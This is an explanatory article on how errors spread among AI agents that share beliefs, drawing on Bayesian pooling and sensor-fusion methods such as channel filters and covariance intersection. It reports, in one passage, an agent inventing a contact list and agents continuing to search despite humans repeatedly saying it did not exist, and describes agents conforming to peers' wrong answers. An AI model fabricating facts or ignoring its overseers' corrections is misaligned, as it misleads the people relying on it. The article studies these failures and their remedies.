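# Error amplification when AI agents share and reuse each other's beliefs

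## Why agreement between agents can mislead

Error amplification occurs when a mistake gains credibility as AI agents pass it around. One agent draws a wrong conclusion. A second reads it and repeats it, and a third, finding two agents in agreement, treats the matter as settled. No agent has made a new observation, but the conclusion looks better supported than it did at the start. People do the same with rumours. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers worked on the problem long before language models existed. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that another report now takes almost no effort to produce, and that the system weighing the reports can now be the same one that multiplied them.

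How much evidence a second agent's agreement adds depends on what that agent has read. If it reads a different set of accounts and also concludes that a company is failing, that is a good reason to take the first agent's conclusion seriously. Its agreement may add no evidence if it has only read the first agent's summary, even though a count of votes would be the same in both cases.

### How agents reuse each other's beliefs

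A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model (a neural network that produces text) in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through software tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and plans again. The AI company Anthropic, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A belief here is a probability or estimate that an agent holds about some fact and may pass on. A report is one message or document that states a belief or a piece of evidence. Its evidence root is the original observation or document from which it derives.

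Beliefs travel between agents by four main routes. The simplest is a direct message. Rijo (2026), in *Agent team*, describes groups of agents that claim tasks from a shared list and write to each other as they work, usually under a lead agent. The sender's conclusions become part of the receiver's input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that the receiver typically builds on a flawed message without checking it, whereas a human colleague might have questioned a dubious figure.

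Summaries can also make agreement misleading. In the Anthropic system that Willison discusses, several subagents search in parallel and condense what they find for a lead agent. Condensing tends to keep the conclusion and omit how it was reached, so two subagents that relied on the same news article can appear to report two separate findings. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how, after a few rounds of summarizing, a connection that an agent only inferred can be mistaken for a verified one.

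Many agents also write to and read from a shared memory, a store of notes that persists between sessions. The Chinese company Tencent launched a product of this kind in August 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, points out that a wrong fact used to mean one user had to repeat an explanation, but now it affects the whole team. According to Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a tentative guess stored in memory can later be retrieved as a fact, unless the agent saved its confidence along with the entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes two more problems, stale entries that keep spreading and entries whose origin nobody can reconstruct.

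The last route, retrieval, is the hardest to notice. An agent searches the web or a company's files and copies passages into its input. If another agent wrote one of those passages, the searching agent has adopted that agent's belief without the two exchanging a message. The passage may be a translation or critique of a source the group has already used, and the text may not show this. It may even derive from the searching agent's own earlier output.

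This can happen even when nobody has designed a team of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) concluded from consultations with industry that organisations in mid-2026 rarely connected their agents on purpose, but that the agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Cutting off all contact between agents would be a poor remedy. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) points out that agents that share nothing spend their time rediscovering what their peers already know, and proposes a shared workspace where they can build on and correct each other's findings.

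### What three agreeing reports are worth

A claim's prior is its probability before some evidence arrives, and its posterior is its probability after accounting for that evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds by how likely the report would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

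Take a claim with a prior of 0.5, which means odds of 1 to 1. An agent that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, reports that the claim is true. That report has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, and the posterior is 4/5, or 0.80. Two more agents, equally good and independent, now report the same thing:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

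Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a posterior of 64/65, about 0.985.

Suppose instead that the second and third agents copied the first. They would have repeated its report whether the claim was true or false, so each contributes a ratio of 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1 and the posterior at 0.80. An aggregator is any rule, program or model that combines several reports into one belief. An aggregator that still multiplies the odds by 4 for each of the three reports is using naive fusion, which means it treats the errors in the reports as independent when they are not. It calculates a 1 in 65 chance of error, but the true chance is 1 in 5, thirteen times higher.

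Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once the truth is fixed, one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. Lin and colleagues give the general formula in logarithms, so that the contributions add, and note that any number of perfectly correlated votes has the weight of one. Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority of a group of independent voters, each equally competent and somewhat more likely to be right than a coin toss, approaches certainty of being right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring that agents are independent because they never talk. Jurors who vote in secret and have never spoken to each other will still err together if they all heard the same misleading witness.

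Philosophers disagree about whether a claim becomes more credible when people who copied it repeat it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers adopt all his opinions, and a rumour that a listener hears again from several more sources. If the listener knows that these sources accepted the rumour uncritically, Goldman thinks, their repetitions should presumably not make it more credible. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this verdict is not true in general. Coady may be right, because a repetition is worthless only if the repeater would have passed on a falsehood just as readily. For example, if an agent is a weak filter that repeats 90% of the true claims it receives and 60% of the false ones, its agreement still multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

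The weight of the next agent's agreement depends on how much more likely that agreement would be if the claim were true than if it were false, *given the reports already in hand*. Bara uses information theory to state the limiting case. If Θ is the unknown fact, R the reports already admitted and Z the new one, then Z adds nothing when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, that is, when Z holds no information about Θ beyond what R already supplies. Whether this condition holds depends on how Z was produced, and Bara proves that nobody can in general establish it by reading the reports.

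### Three causes of false consensus

A group has reached a false consensus when it agrees on a wrong conclusion, or when its agreement looks better supported than it is. False consensus has different causes, and a fix for one can be useless against another.

Double counting means treating reports that share an evidence root as separate evidence. In an example from Bara, three analysts predict that a firm will default, but all three took the prediction from the same credit-rating report. Isolating the analysts from each other or replacing them with analysts of a different kind would not help, because a wrong rating would mislead them all. The remedy is to trace each report to its root and weigh it accordingly, which requires provenance, a record of the sources and steps behind a report. Discarding every reading after the first would be a mistake, because a second reader may notice something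 the first one missed, but all the readings together cannot contain more information about the firm than the rating report did.

Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together because agents share a source, a model or training data. Of these, a shared model is the hardest to detect from provenance. Reid and colleagues (2025) gave the example of five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, that miss the same scheme because the model misclassifies the fraudsters' wording. The agents may make this same mistake even if their sources are sound and each examined different records. A check that fails differently, such as another model, a fixed rule or a person, can help. Models from different companies may still share errors, since they often learn from overlapping data. Where varied checks are not available, an aggregator can give less weight to agreement among agents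 with a history of failing together, and *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory that tracks this history.

Conformity means changing an answer because other agents hold a different one, without new evidence. For example, an agent works out the correct dose of a drug, sees that two peers have written down another figure, and adopts theirs. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues link this to developers training models to be agreeable to users, a tendency that carries over to other agents. Their suggested controls include hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own, and varying the order in which agents contribute. Neither measure would help with the five fraud detectors, whose errors did not depend on seeing each other's answers.

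The votes alone may not reveal which cause is at work. Take again a second agent that agrees with the first 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. At least three quite different agents fit this description:

- One relies on the first agent's document half the time, and then simply reproduces its answer. The other half of the time it has an independent document and is right 80% of the time. Its rates of agreement are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
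- Another never sees the first agent's document, but its model is so similar that on half of all questions it gives the same answer, right or wrong. The sums are the same.
- A third forms its own independent judgement, right 80% of the time, and gives way in half the cases where it differs from the first agent. Its rates are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

All three agents multiply the odds by 1.5, where an independent agent would have multiplied them by 4. Two agreeing reports then justify a belief of 6/7, about 0.86, instead of 16/17, about 0.94. If somebody collects the answers before the agents see each other's, the conforming agent's factor returns to 4, but the other two agents' factors stay at 1.5. Real groups can easily combine the causes, for example when agents run on the same model, read the same page and then discuss it. Lin and colleagues make a related point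 about automatic corrections, that discounting votes by who influenced whom addresses a different part of the problem than discounting them by stated confidence.

### Wrong answers and unjustified confidence

Copying can make a group overconfident without making its answers less accurate. Three copies of one report lead to the same answer as the report alone, so the group is still right 80% of the time, although a majority of three independent agents would be right about 90% of the time. The error is in the 0.985 confidence attached to the answer, and anyone who checks only how often the group is right will miss it.

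The figure matters when a decision depends on it. If a company lets an agent make payments without human review whenever its belief exceeds 0.95, three copies of one report are enough to trigger a payment, even though the correctly calculated belief would be too low to allow it.

Unjustified confidence also makes later correction harder. Suppose the claim is false, and two new independent agents, each right 80% of the time, say so. Each report divides the odds by 4. Starting from the justified odds of 4 to 1, the group ends at 1 to 4, a belief of 0.20, and now considers the claim probably false. Starting from 64 to 1, it ends at 4 to 1 and still gives the false claim a probability of 0.80. It would need a third contrary report just to reach even odds. The excess confidence has led the group to the wrong answer, and each further copy that the aggregator mistakes for new evidence cancels out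 one genuine correction.

Something similar seems to have happened in the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, email and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name while looking for the list, and agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. This is a single anecdote, and *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much of the agents' persistence came from the file and how much from their own stored memories. Having models from different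 companies in the group was not enough to stop the error.

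## Two trackers that exchange estimates

Engineers who build sensor networks have dealt with double counting for about forty years. Several radars may follow the same ship, each with its own tracker, a program that turns readings into a running estimate of the ship's position. Trackers often send each other these estimates instead of the raw readings, which would take more bandwidth. Each estimate is a report whose evidence root is the readings, which the receiving tracker never gets.

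Each estimate has a variance, which is its average squared error, and a precision, which is the inverse of the variance. When two estimates have independent errors, the best way to combine them is to average them, weighting each by its precision. The precision of the result is the sum of their precisions. *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001) derives this rule for any number of sensors. Adding precisions corresponds to multiplying odds for a yes-or-no claim, and both assume independence.

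### Ten exchanges without new data

Suppose trackers A and B each take one reading of the position of a ship at anchor. Each reading has a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 100 metres, so its variance is 1 when distance is measured in units of 100 metres. The trackers exchange estimates, and each adds the two precisions (1 divided by the variance) to get 1 + 1 = 2. The variance falls to 1/2 and the typical error to 71 metres, which is correct for two independent readings.

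Then they exchange again. Each holds an estimate of precision 2, receives another of precision 2, and arrives at 4. The precision should have stayed at 2, because both estimates derive from the same two readings. A third exchange gives 8, and the tenth gives

2¹⁰ = 1024

The stated variance is now 1/1024 and the stated typical error is about 3 metres, but the actual typical error is still 71 metres. The estimated position has not changed since the first exchange, because averaging two identical numbers gives the same number. The fault is in the coverage, the share of cases in which the stated interval contains the true position. The trackers' 95% interval extends 6 metres to either side of the estimate and contains the ship about 7% of the time.

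The pair's estimate is also nearly impossible to correct. A new reading with variance 1 should get a weight of 1/(2 + 1), or one third, but it gets 1/(1024 + 1), about 0.1%. If the old estimate is 150 metres off and the new reading is exact, the estimate should move by 50 metres but moves by only about 15 centimetres. Further exchanges don't fix this imbalance, because they multiply the old evidence along with the new.

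### Errors from the target's own motion

Ships and aircraft move, so a tracker has to predict where its target will be at the next reading, and it increases the variance to allow for manoeuvres it can't predict. The added variance slows the runaway precision in the example. Unpredictable manoeuvres can also give two trackers related errors even if they have never exchanged a message. If both predict that an aircraft will fly straight and the pilot turns left, both estimates end up too far to the right. Engineers call the unpredictable part of the motion "process noise". The trackers share it even when their sensors' errors are independent, much as the five fraud detectors in the previous section shared a blind spot.

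Bar-Shalom and Campo (1986), in *The Effect of the Common Process Noise on the Two-Sensor Fused-Track Covariance*, calculated how much this matters for a simple kind of tracker. If the errors were independent, combining two estimates would shrink the area of uncertainty to 50% of what one sensor achieves. Because the trackers share the target's motion, the area shrinks only to about 70% over a wide range of process noise. A second tracker therefore still helps, but fusion that assumes independent errors overstates the gain.

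If the correlation is known, the aggregator can put it into the combination. Write v₁ and v₂ for the two variances and c for the covariance, the average product of the two errors. In one dimension, the formulas that Durrant-Whyte gives become

weight of the second estimate = (v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

combined variance = v₁ − (v₁ − c)² / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

When both variances equal 1, the combined variance is (1 + c)/2. It is 0.5 for independent errors, 0.7 for a covariance of 0.4, and 1 for a perfect copy, which adds no information. If the second estimate is the first with extra noise added, c equals v₁ and the second estimate gets a weight of zero.

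The difficulty is to know c. Durrant-Whyte shows how to compute it step by step. Let q be the variance of the target's unpredictable motion in one time step, and w₁ and w₂ the weights that the trackers give to their newest readings. Then

new c = (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(c + q)

Each movement adds to the shared error, and each new reading reduces it. For example, if q and the variance of the readings are both 1, each tracker settles at a variance of 0.62, and the covariance between their errors is 0.17. The combined variance is then 0.39, but naive fusion would give 0.31. The calculation requires the weights that both trackers used at every step. A designer can work these out in advance for two fixed radars, but hardly for a network in which sensors drop out. Nobody has comparable figures for two language models.

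### Subtracting what both sides already have

Repeated exchange has an exact remedy, the channel filter. Grime and Durrant-Whyte (1994), in *Data Fusion in Decentralized Sensor Networks*, described an algorithm for networks in which no node sees the whole, and it gives the same result as a central computer that receives everything. The idea is to keep a record, on each link between two nodes, of the information that both already have. Whenever the nodes combine their estimates, they subtract it:

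combined precision = A's precision + B's precision − common precision

In the example of the anchored ship, the record starts empty. The first exchange gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the record becomes 2. The second gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and so does every later one. When A takes a fresh reading, A's precision rises to 3. The next exchange then gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the new reading has its proper weight of one third. The filter applies the same subtraction to the estimates, each multiplied by its precision, so the position is also correct. If a link fails, the difference accumulates, and the nodes can send it in one message once the link is back.

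Pearl had arrived at much the same operation while working on a problem in artificial intelligence. Each node in his networks holds the probabilities for one variable, such as a disease or one of its symptoms. A stronger belief in the disease makes the symptom more likely, and a more likely symptom supports the disease. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl asked how two such nodes could avoid an "infinite updating loop" once they began to communicate. His answer was that a message to a neighbour must not count what came from that neighbour. In his scheme, the receiving node removes its own contribution by dividing the incoming message by the last message it sent to that neighbour.

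Two nodes, A and B, hold beliefs about the same claim, and both start at odds of 1 to 1. B has evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, and sends that factor to A. A moves to 4 to 1 and sends its belief back. B divides that belief by the factor of 4 it sent, which leaves a factor of 1, so B stays at 4 to 1. Without the division, B would count its own evidence twice and move to 16 to 1. Division becomes subtraction in logarithms, so Pearl's rule and the channel filter remove the same information.

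Both are exact on a tree, a network in which only one path connects any two nodes. Cutting any link in a tree splits the network in two, so any information that the nodes at the ends of that link have in common must have crossed it, and a record kept on the link is complete. Pearl proved that in a tree new evidence reaches every node in a single pass, after which all the beliefs equal the correct posteriors. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) lists further conditions for trackers of moving targets. The nodes must exchange messages at every time step without delay, and the models must be linear with normally distributed noise.

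### Loops and data incest

Channel filters can count a reading twice when trackers are linked in a ring. Suppose A is linked to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each tracker takes one reading of variance 1, and every link has a channel filter. After the first round of exchanges, A has its own reading and those of B and D, for a total precision of 3. In the second round, C's reading reaches A through both B and D. Each link's record contains only what crossed that link, so A adds C's reading twice and arrives at a precision of 5 instead of the correct 4.

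From then on the stated precision rises by 2 in every round. In the fourth round, A's own first reading comes back from both B and D, and A counts it as two new pieces of evidence. After ten rounds each tracker's stated precision is 21. This is far below the 59,049 that naive fusion would reach by tripling the precision each round, but it is still five times too high and growing. Pearl's division has the same weakness, because it removes what a neighbour sent directly but not what travelled round the ring. On some networks with a single loop, his rule still settles on the most probable answer and gets only its probability wrong.

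Engineers call this kind of double counting data incest, as in *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003). A loop of three nodes is enough to cause it. In *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, a central node receives two sets of tracks, and one sensor has contributed to both. If the central node received three readings of variance 1 and treated them as independent when two were the same reading, it would give the repeated sensor a weight of two thirds instead of one half. It would calculate a variance of 1/3, but the true variance of its estimate would be 5/9, slightly worse than the 1/2 it could have achieved by weighting the two sensors equally. The copied reading pulls the estimate towards itself, which did not happen with the two symmetrical trackers and the anchored ship.

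People who learn from each other's conclusions can have the same problem. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) analyses online ratings, where each reviewer has read earlier reviews and influences later ones. In the simulations of *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), the estimates were visibly biased until an algorithm removed the repeated information, and the agent in contact with all the others was affected most. This is worrying for teams of language-model agents, because a lead agent is usually in contact with all the others.

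Durrant-Whyte explains that in a network with loops, two nodes generally can't work out from local information what they have in common. He suggests three ways round this. The network can switch off redundant links until only a tree remains, but Thompson and Durrant-Whyte (2010) note in *Decentralised data fusion in 2-tree sensor networks* that the failure of a single node splits a tree. The nodes can use conservative fusion, such as covariance intersection, which assumes the worst about the overlap. Or they can tag each piece of information with its origin, so that a receiver recognises what it already has. Durrant-Whyte thought tags would not scale to large networks and data sets.

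### The same rule for language-model agents

Documents can carry tags more easily than radar estimates, because an agent can pass on the original sentence instead of a number computed from it. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) describes a communication system built on this principle and cites both Pearl and the channel filter as precedents. The term "inhibitory message passing" comes from models of the brain in which inhibition cancels strong, widely shared signals and lets weak ones through.

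They tested it on tasks in which all the agents share the same evidence and a few agents each have one further piece. In their example, all the agents read a patient's chart, which suggests a heart attack. Three agents also have one test result each, and together the results point to a torn aorta. Under ordinary message passing, each agent reads other agents' complete messages, so it repeatedly receives the chart and the heart attack diagnosis.

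Siboni and colleagues put a router between the agents. The router matches rare words to detect when a message restates a sentence from its sender's own evidence, and forwards the original sentence. It drops the senders' reasoning and answers. It delivers each sentence at most once per round, and only to agents whose own evidence lacks it. A second path to the same receiver then does no harm, because the router forms a set of sentences, and adding a duplicate to a set doesn't change it. The channel filter had to add and subtract amounts of precision, which don't show whose readings contributed to them.

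The main experiment used groups of 4 to 32 agents, all running either Qwen3-8B or Olmo-3-7B, two small open models. The agents first answered alone, then exchanged messages for six rounds and voted. Averaged over group sizes, the router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points on three sets of problems and reduced the amount of text processed by 10 to 46%. In groups running the commercial models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy rose by 63 and 59 points, respectively. These gains are so large partly because the shared evidence in two of the three sets favours a wrong answer, so ordinary groups scored below chance. In the third set, the shared evidence was not enough to determine an answer, and the gain was still about 40 points. When 32 agents searched for their own evidence, the gain was 19 to 32 points.

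Tests of partial versions of the router show which part of the design accounts for its performance. The table gives the percentage of groups of 16 that answered correctly on medical and other multiple-choice problems from a test called HiddenBench and on navigation puzzles.

| What each agent receives | HiddenBench, Qwen3 | HiddenBench, Olmo | Puzzles, Qwen3 | Puzzles, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
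| Whole messages from six others | 6 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Original sentences, every copy | 53 | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Original sentences, one copy each | 75 | 70 | 84 | 68 |
| One copy each, only if missing | 86 | 79 | 90 | 81 |

On HiddenBench, the biggest improvement came from replacing whole messages with original sentences, before the router removed any copies. Much of the damage there seems to have come from conformity. When Siboni and colleagues added the senders' reasoning and answers back alongside the routed evidence, accuracy fell from 88% to 44% for Qwen3 and from 88% to 54% for Olmo. On the puzzles, removing copies mattered far more.

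Repetition can lower accuracy even when no other agent gives an opinion. In another test, single agents received all the private evidence once, with up to eight copies of each shared sentence. Eight copies lowered the share of correct answers on HiddenBench from 78% to 70% for Qwen3 and from 67% to 44% for Olmo. On the puzzles, the share fell from 75% to 25% for Qwen3 and from 54% to 9% for Olmo. An ideal reasoner would have ignored the copies. It is hard to tell from these results whether the models treated the copies as extra evidence or lost track of the other evidence in a longer text. Siboni and colleagues scored only answers, so their experiments don't show whether the router reduces errors in agents' stated confidence, which were the trackers' problem.

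The router needs a record of where each sentence came from. It counts identical sentences as one piece of evidence, so it would discard a real confirmation if two agents independently observed the same thing and described it in the same words. It would also be little use for plans or code, where agents need intermediate results that no original document contains. It can't help when an agent receives more distinct evidence than the agent can combine. On problems where the amount of necessary evidence grew with the group, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 99% with 8 agents to 17% with 64.

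The router also doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Siboni and colleagues gave one agent in each group of 16 a false "official update" that supported the wrong answer. Accuracy with the router fell from 88% to 82% for Qwen3 and from 88% to 79% for Olmo. It fell much more, by 34 and 48 points, in groups where every agent held all the evidence from the start, including the false update. The router may have limited the damage because it forwards a sentence only after its holder has restated it.

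## Covariance intersection for estimates with unknown overlap

Channel filters and tags need a record of what two agents have in common, which many networks lack. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of road traffic in which vehicles, pedestrians and ground stations exchange estimates, and it soon becomes impossible to tell which sensor supplied what. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for such cases, covariance intersection, which uses only the two estimates and their stated variances. It is the standard method of conservative fusion, which combines reports so that the stated uncertainty is never too small, whatever the correlation between them.

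### The rule and its guarantee

Naive fusion adds the two precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

fused precision = w × precision of A + (1 − w) × precision of B

The fused estimate uses the same weights:

fused estimate = [w × precision of A × estimate of A + (1 − w) × precision of B × estimate of B] / fused precision

The rule amounts to dividing A's variance by w and B's by 1 − w, then combining the two estimates as if they were independent. With w = 1/2, both variances double before the combination. This inflation is large enough to make up for any correlation between their errors.

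A position has two coordinates, so its uncertainty is described by a covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction. The inverse of that matrix is the precision. Every weight w gives a safe result, so the user picks the one with the smallest uncertainty, usually by minimising either the trace (the sum of the variances along the axes) or the determinant (which grows with the area of the region of uncertainty). Always using w = 1/2 avoids this calculation, but the result can be more uncertain than one of the original estimates. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, one estimate has variances (1, 1) on two axes and the other has (10, 0.5). Equal weights give a total variance of 2.48, compared with 2 for the first estimate alone.

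The guarantee has a short proof. Let a and b be the errors of the two estimates, v₁ and v₂ their stated variances, and V the fused variance. The fused error is then wx + (1 − w)y, where x = Va/v₁ and y = Vb/v₂. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares:

(wx + (1 − w)y)² ≤ wx² + (1 − w)y²

If the average of a² is at most v₁, the average of x² is at most V²/v₁, and the same goes for y² and v₂. The average squared error of the fused estimate is therefore at most

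V² × (w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂) = V² × 1/V = V

The covariance does not appear in this bound, so the bound holds for any correlation between the two inputs. The proof does assume that neither input's stated variance is smaller than its true variance. For estimates with several coordinates, the same argument holds in every direction.

If the inputs do not understate their uncertainty, neither does the result, so it can be used as an input to the next fusion. Trackers in a ring can therefore pass estimates around any number of times without becoming overconfident. Forsling and colleagues simulated a car and a truck that exchange estimates while tracking a van as it turns left at a junction. Under naive fusion, the car's estimate became so confident that it overshot the turn. Under covariance intersection, it did not overshoot. They show only one run, which they call typical.

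### Two examples

When covariance intersection fuses two estimates of one quantity, each with variance 1, the fused precision is w + (1 − w) = 1 for every weight w, so the variance stays at 1. Naive fusion would give a variance of 1/2. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) uses this case to show why the fused estimate should not be more precise than the originals, because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

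Either rule can get the coverage wrong. If the two estimates are copies, the 95% interval from naive fusion is too narrow and contains the truth only 83% of the time. If they are independent, their average has a true variance of 1/2, and the 95% interval from covariance intersection is wider than it needs to be, containing the truth 99.4% of the time. For the anchored ship, covariance intersection would put the typical error at 100 metres after any number of exchanges. The true figure is 71 metres, and the figure from naive fusion fell to 3.

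If the variances are 1 and 4 instead, the best weight is w = 1, and the rule keeps the better estimate. For a single number, covariance intersection therefore does not improve on the better of the two estimates. If the two trackers take turns being more precise, the fused estimate also jumps back and forth between them.

The rule is more useful when each estimate is good at something different. Suppose A has variances of 1 north–south and 4 east–west, and B has 4 and 1. With w = 1/2, the fused precision on each axis is

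1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625

so the variances are (1.6, 1.6). The total falls from 5 to 3.2. Naive fusion would give precisions of 1.25 and variances of (0.8, 0.8), exactly half as large. If the two estimates had nearly the same strengths, the gain would all but vanish.

### Pooling probabilities

For a yes-or-no claim, the counterpart of averaging precisions is averaging the logarithms of the odds. This is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean:

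fused odds = (odds of A)^w × (odds of B)^(1 − w)

When two estimates are normal distributions, covariance intersection gives the same result as raising them to the powers w and 1 − w, multiplying them and rescaling the product.

Two agents who each believe a claim with probability 0.8 hold odds of 4 to 1. The geometric mean of 4 and 4 is 4, so the pooled belief stays at 0.8. If one agent is at 0.8 and the other at 0.6, their odds are 4 and 1.5, and equal weights give

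√(4 × 1.5) = 2.45

which is a probability of 0.71. If the agents had started from an even prior and had independent evidence, the odds would be 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the probability 0.86.

The geometric mean also avoids counting the prior twice. Suppose two agents start with a belief of 0.1 in a claim, or odds of 1 to 9, and each finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Each now has odds of 4 to 9, or a belief of 0.31. Multiplying their odds together gives 16 to 81, or a belief of 0.16, which is lower than either agent's belief because the low prior is counted twice. The geometric mean leaves the belief at 0.31. If the evidence is independent, the correct belief is 0.64, but an aggregator can calculate this only if it knows the prior and knows that the evidence is independent.

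Covariance intersection loses some of its guarantee when applied to probabilities. A tracker reports an estimate and a variance, and the method keeps the fused variance from being understated. An agent's probability expresses both the estimate and its uncertainty in a single number. Suppose A is at 0.8 after reading one document, and B is at 0.6 after reading the same document plus another that points the other way. B has all the evidence, so 0.6 is correct, and the pooled 0.71 is too confident. Forsling and colleagues note that researchers still lack a proper general definition of conservative fusion outside the linear case.

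Pooling still has a weaker guarantee. If each agent is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, the pooled belief never scores worse than the weighted average of the agents' scores, whether the claim is true or false and however their evidence overlaps. For agents with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, the pooled belief beats that average by about 0.025 in both cases. The agents' evidence might still have supported a far better score.

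Choosing w to minimise the stated uncertainty would always select the agent whose probability is closest to 0 or 1. An extreme probability isn't evidence of a good agent in the way that a small variance may be evidence of a good sensor, so equal weights or weights based on track records seem safer.

### Idempotence, and what copies can still do

A rule is idempotent if combining a belief with its own copy changes nothing. Covariance intersection has this property because w × p + (1 − w) × p = p for any precision p. Naive fusion lacks it, which is why repeated exchange made the trackers so confident.

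The property also helps when the overlap is only partial. Suppose A and B each have one private reading of precision 1, and both have also received the same third reading, again of precision 1. Each holds a total of 2. Naive fusion would give 4, when the correct total is 3. Covariance intersection with w = 1/2 gives

1/2 (A's reading) + 1/2 (B's reading) + 1 (shared reading) = 2

The shared reading counts exactly once, even though no one identified it as shared. But each private reading counts only half, so the fused estimate is no more precise than either tracker's own.

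Copies can still outvote a dissenter when pooling is idempotent. If one agent is at 0.8 and another at 0.2, equal weights put the pooled belief at 0.5. If a copy of the first agent is added and each of the three gets a weight of 1/3, the pooled belief rises to 0.61. With nine agents at 0.8, eight of them copies, and the dissenter still at 0.2, it reaches 0.75. Naive fusion of the same ten beliefs would give odds of about 65,000 to 1. Pooling limits the damage, since no number of copies can push the group past 0.8.

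The order of combination can matter too. If an aggregator pools reports two at a time with equal weights, the last report always gets half the weight. Pooling 0.8 with 0.8 and then with 0.2 gives 0.5, while pooling 0.8 with 0.2 and then with the other 0.8 gives 0.67. Combining all the reports at once avoids this, and for trackers it can also give a tighter result. In one example with three estimates, Forsling and colleagues obtained a total variance of 8.41 in sequence and 7.89 in a single step.

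### The price of not knowing the correlation

Covariance intersection can discard real evidence. If ten agents each report 0.8, based on independent evidence and an even prior, their combined evidence justifies odds of about a million to one, but covariance intersection leaves the pooled estimate at 0.8. No number of such agents can reach the 0.95 that the company in the first section required for a payment without human review. That is the right result if the agents all read the same document, but otherwise the company pays for human reviews it didn't need.

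For trackers, the loss is smaller than the larger stated variance suggests. With w = 1/2, the fused estimate is the same as under naive fusion, and only the stated variance doubles. Accuracy suffers later, when the next reading gets too much weight. Suppose two independent estimates with variance 1 are fused, giving a true variance of 1/2 but a stated variance of 1. A new independent reading with variance 1 then gets a weight of one half instead of one third, and the resulting variance is 0.375 instead of the achievable 0.333. On the scale of the anchored ship, that is a typical error of 61 metres instead of 58. Trackers can also limit the loss by applying the rule only where they need it. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms in which a node adds its own new measurement at full weight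 and then fuses its neighbours' estimates conservatively.

Leonardos and Daniilidis (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations*, still found covariance intersection too cautious. In one of their examples, a tracker with variances (5, 5) receives a measurement of only the first coordinate. Covariance intersection returns (3, 6), which makes the second coordinate less certain, because it applies one weight w to all the coordinates. Their method chooses the combination with the smallest total variance under the worst possible correlation, and it returns (1, 5). For two estimates with variances (5, 5) and (3, 7), it gives (3, 5), while covariance intersection gives (3.79, 5.79).

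The smaller variances come with a weaker guarantee. The method in effect gets (3, 5) by taking the first coordinate from one estimate and the second from the other. Each variance is correct, and so is their sum. But the two errors may be positively correlated, in which case the error along the diagonal between the axes can have a variance of 7.9, while the stated matrix implies 4. A ship's pilot who has to clear a rock to the north-east, for example, would want a guarantee that holds in every direction.

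*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that covariance intersection gives the smallest safe bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, it is not necessarily the best rule. The waste therefore comes from not knowing the correlation, and learning something about it is the way to reduce that waste.

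### Using what is known about the overlap

Often somebody knows that part of an error must be independent, for example because two sensors took separate measurements. Split covariance intersection divides each variance into a part d that may be correlated and a part e that is independent, and inflates only d:

fused precision = 1 / (d₁/w + e₁) + 1 / (d₂/(1 − w) + e₂)

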